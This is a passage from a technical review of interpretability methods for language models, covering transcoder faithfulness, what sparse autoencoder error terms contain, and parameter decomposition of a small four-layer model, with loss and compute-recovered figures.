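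*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrated the problem in a toy model whose true computation was known. The transcoder matched the model's behaviour but replaced multi-step calculations with sums of one-step calculations, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary, but the toy result means that even a replacement that reproduced every output might not support the claim that the suite accounts for every computation.

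A claim about the whole model would also have to hold beyond one prompt. The direct connection between two transcoder latents is the same for every text, so one could try to read the model's general circuits from these connections. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the strongest connections join latents that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. Weighting connections by how often their latents fire together makes them easier to interpret, but it also hides cases where one latent consistently prevents another from firing.

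### Replacing attention too

The replacement models described so far use the original attention layers, so even a perfect score would cover only the MLPs. Kamath and colleagues rejected multi-token transcoders and SAEs on the attention outputs for their graphs, though either would have covered attention as well. With either one, errors accumulated from layer to layer because the residual stream sums the errors of every sublayer, and error nodes dominated the resulting explanations.

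The chosen residual-stream SAEs don't have this problem, because each one describes the original model's residual vector afresh. This helps explain a recorded run, but it doesn't show whether the dictionaries can run the model without the original activations.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) gives a small example of a fuller replacement, with Lorsa modules trained for attention and transcoders for the MLPs of a two-layer transformer. The researchers found a clear induction circuit in the combined replacement but no more interesting behaviour involving the transcoders, which they attribute to the model's limited ability. Recovering one known circuit in two layers is encouraging but weak evidence about models with dozens of layers.

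### What is in the error term

The errors would matter less to an inventory if they were just noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using 329 dictionaries from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. For each dictionary, they trained a linear map to predict the error term from the original activation. On other tokens, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary.

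If no latent represents the direction of a unit vector $u$, the dictionary's error contains $(u \cdot x)\,u$, which a linear map can predict from the activation $x$. The predictable part of the error therefore suggests that the dictionary has failed to learn whole regions of activation space. The reconstructions were also about 10% too short, but Engels and colleagues checked that this couldn't account for the error's predictability.

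Thresholds can produce the other, nonlinear part of the error. Suppose a latent's threshold is 1. When its property has strength 0.8, the latent does not activate and leaves an error of 0.8, but at strength 3 it activates and leaves none. To test whether the encoder caused the nonlinear error, Engels and colleagues kept the latents' directions and used a slower search to choose which ones to activate. This reduced the unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part, so better encoding alone seems unlikely to remove that part.

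#### Errors that remain as dictionaries widen

At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear part's share of the activation's variance stayed roughly constant as dictionaries became wider at a fixed L0. Almost all the benefit of extra width there came from reducing the linear part. In the other layers tested, which had fewer dictionaries to compare, the nonlinear part fell somewhat with width.

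If the pattern in the middle layers continues, making dictionaries wider won't remove the nonlinear error. The curve fitted to the total error suggests that some linear error would remain as well. Wider dictionaries also tend to have high error on the same tokens as narrower ones, so the extra latents don't specifically fix the worst errors. Allowing more active latents per token reduces the nonlinear error but makes the description harder to read.

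#### Structure and effects

Engels and colleagues looked for structure in the error by training new SAEs separately on its linear and nonlinear parts. The error came from a 16K dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, and the two parts were about the same size. The SAE trained on the linear part explained about 46% of that part's variance, compared with 41% for the nonlinear part. Its latents were also about five percentage points more interpretable in an automated test. The linear part therefore probably contains more of the features that the original dictionary missed, but a sparse dictionary could describe a fair amount of either part.

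Both parts also affect the model's predictions. Adding either one back to the reconstruction recovered the model's loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. The error may do more damage than its size suggests. Engels and colleagues recount that Gurnee (2024) found SAE errors raise the loss more than random changes of the same length. Follow-up studies found no such difference when they compared the errors with changes in the direction from one real activation to another. The errors are therefore less unusual but just as harmful, because the model responds strongly to such changes.

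The other dictionaries in a suite recover only a little of what one dictionary misses. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the residual-stream error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from the SAE reconstructions of the previous residual stream and the attention and MLP outputs that feed into it. None of these reconstructions explained more than about 10% of the error. Smith and colleagues showed with harmful-intent probes that such errors cause practical problems on unfamiliar prompts.

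### Decomposing the model's own parts

Some methods avoid reconstruction errors by working with the original model's components. The residual stream is exactly the sum of the token embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs, so one can trace credit for a prediction back through these components without approximating any activation. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) traces credit through MLPs and attention heads, showing whether each step ran through a head's queries, keys or values and how much credit each token in the prompt receives. The method still needs rules for dividing credit at each nonlinear step. When GPT-2 Small had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, the method gave that name the most credit in 97% of prompts. The paper also applies the method to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. However, the method's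 units are whole heads and MLPs, and each may do many unrelated things.

Parameter decomposition divides the weights more finely. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, developed a version that was cheaper to run than earlier ones and tested it on toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then extended the approach to a small language model. Each weight matrix becomes a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents, plus a remainder:

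$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta.$$

Subcomponent $c$ adds the direction $U_c$ to the output in proportion to how much of the direction $V_c$ is present in its input. The subcomponents and the remainder $\Delta$ add up exactly to the original weights. The aim is a decomposition in which each token needs only a few subcomponents.

Training works as follows:

1. A separate network assigns each subcomponent an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 on every token.
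2. The method multiplies each subcomponent by a factor $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 may shrink by any amount or disappear.
3. Training penalises any change in the model's output. It also penalises high importance values, so that a subcomponent counts as important only when the model needs it.

The method chooses some of the factors at random and others adversarially, by searching for the combination that changes the output most. Removing all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents together would be too easy a test, because their effects can cancel. Suppose one subcomponent adds 1 to an output and another subtracts 1. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so the model uses both.

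#### Results on a whole small model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed all 24 weight matrices in its attention layers and MLPs, leaving out only the embedding and unembedding. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and on average 205 were active per token.

The method covers every layer, so its scores are for a replacement of the whole model. In the table, "compute recovered" is the share of its training that the original model had completed when its loss matched the replacement's. None of the replacements includes the remainder $\Delta$.

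| What runs | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random factors between importance and 1 | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 0.23 rise in loss for the subcomponents with any importance returns the model to an early stage of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that when OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE replaced just one layer of GPT-4, the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. The comparison is loose because the models differ so much in size and training, but it shows that a small rise in loss can correspond to a large drop in effective training compute.

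The team also compared their parameter decomposition with transcoders that replaced all four MLPs at once. At equal sparsity, the decomposition raised the loss less. But it had been trained to preserve the model's final output, and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's activations. When the researchers trained both methods on matching objectives, the decomposition no longer had a clear lead. However, the transcoders tended to fit whichever objective they were trained on and do worse on others, while the decomposition did not show this pattern.

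The method also covers where attention goes, because it decomposes the query and key matrices. Its attention subcomponents usually span several heads, and pairs of query and key subcomponents produce the attention scores. For example, one query subcomponent is active on some verbs, such as "is", and combines with a key subcomponent to detect "it" followed by such a verb. This resembles the pair weights between latents, except that the units come from the model weights that compute the scores.

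Parameter decomposition is closer than a list of features to what a complete account of the model's computation needs. But the evidence comes from a very small model, with about 1/120 as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B. Some subcomponents also seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether the input pointed along their direction or against it.

The adversarial test shows another limit. The divergence between the replacement's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful factors, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. Some combinations of the subcomponents labelled unimportant can therefore still severely distort the predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, and it remains unclear how robust a faithful decomposition should be.
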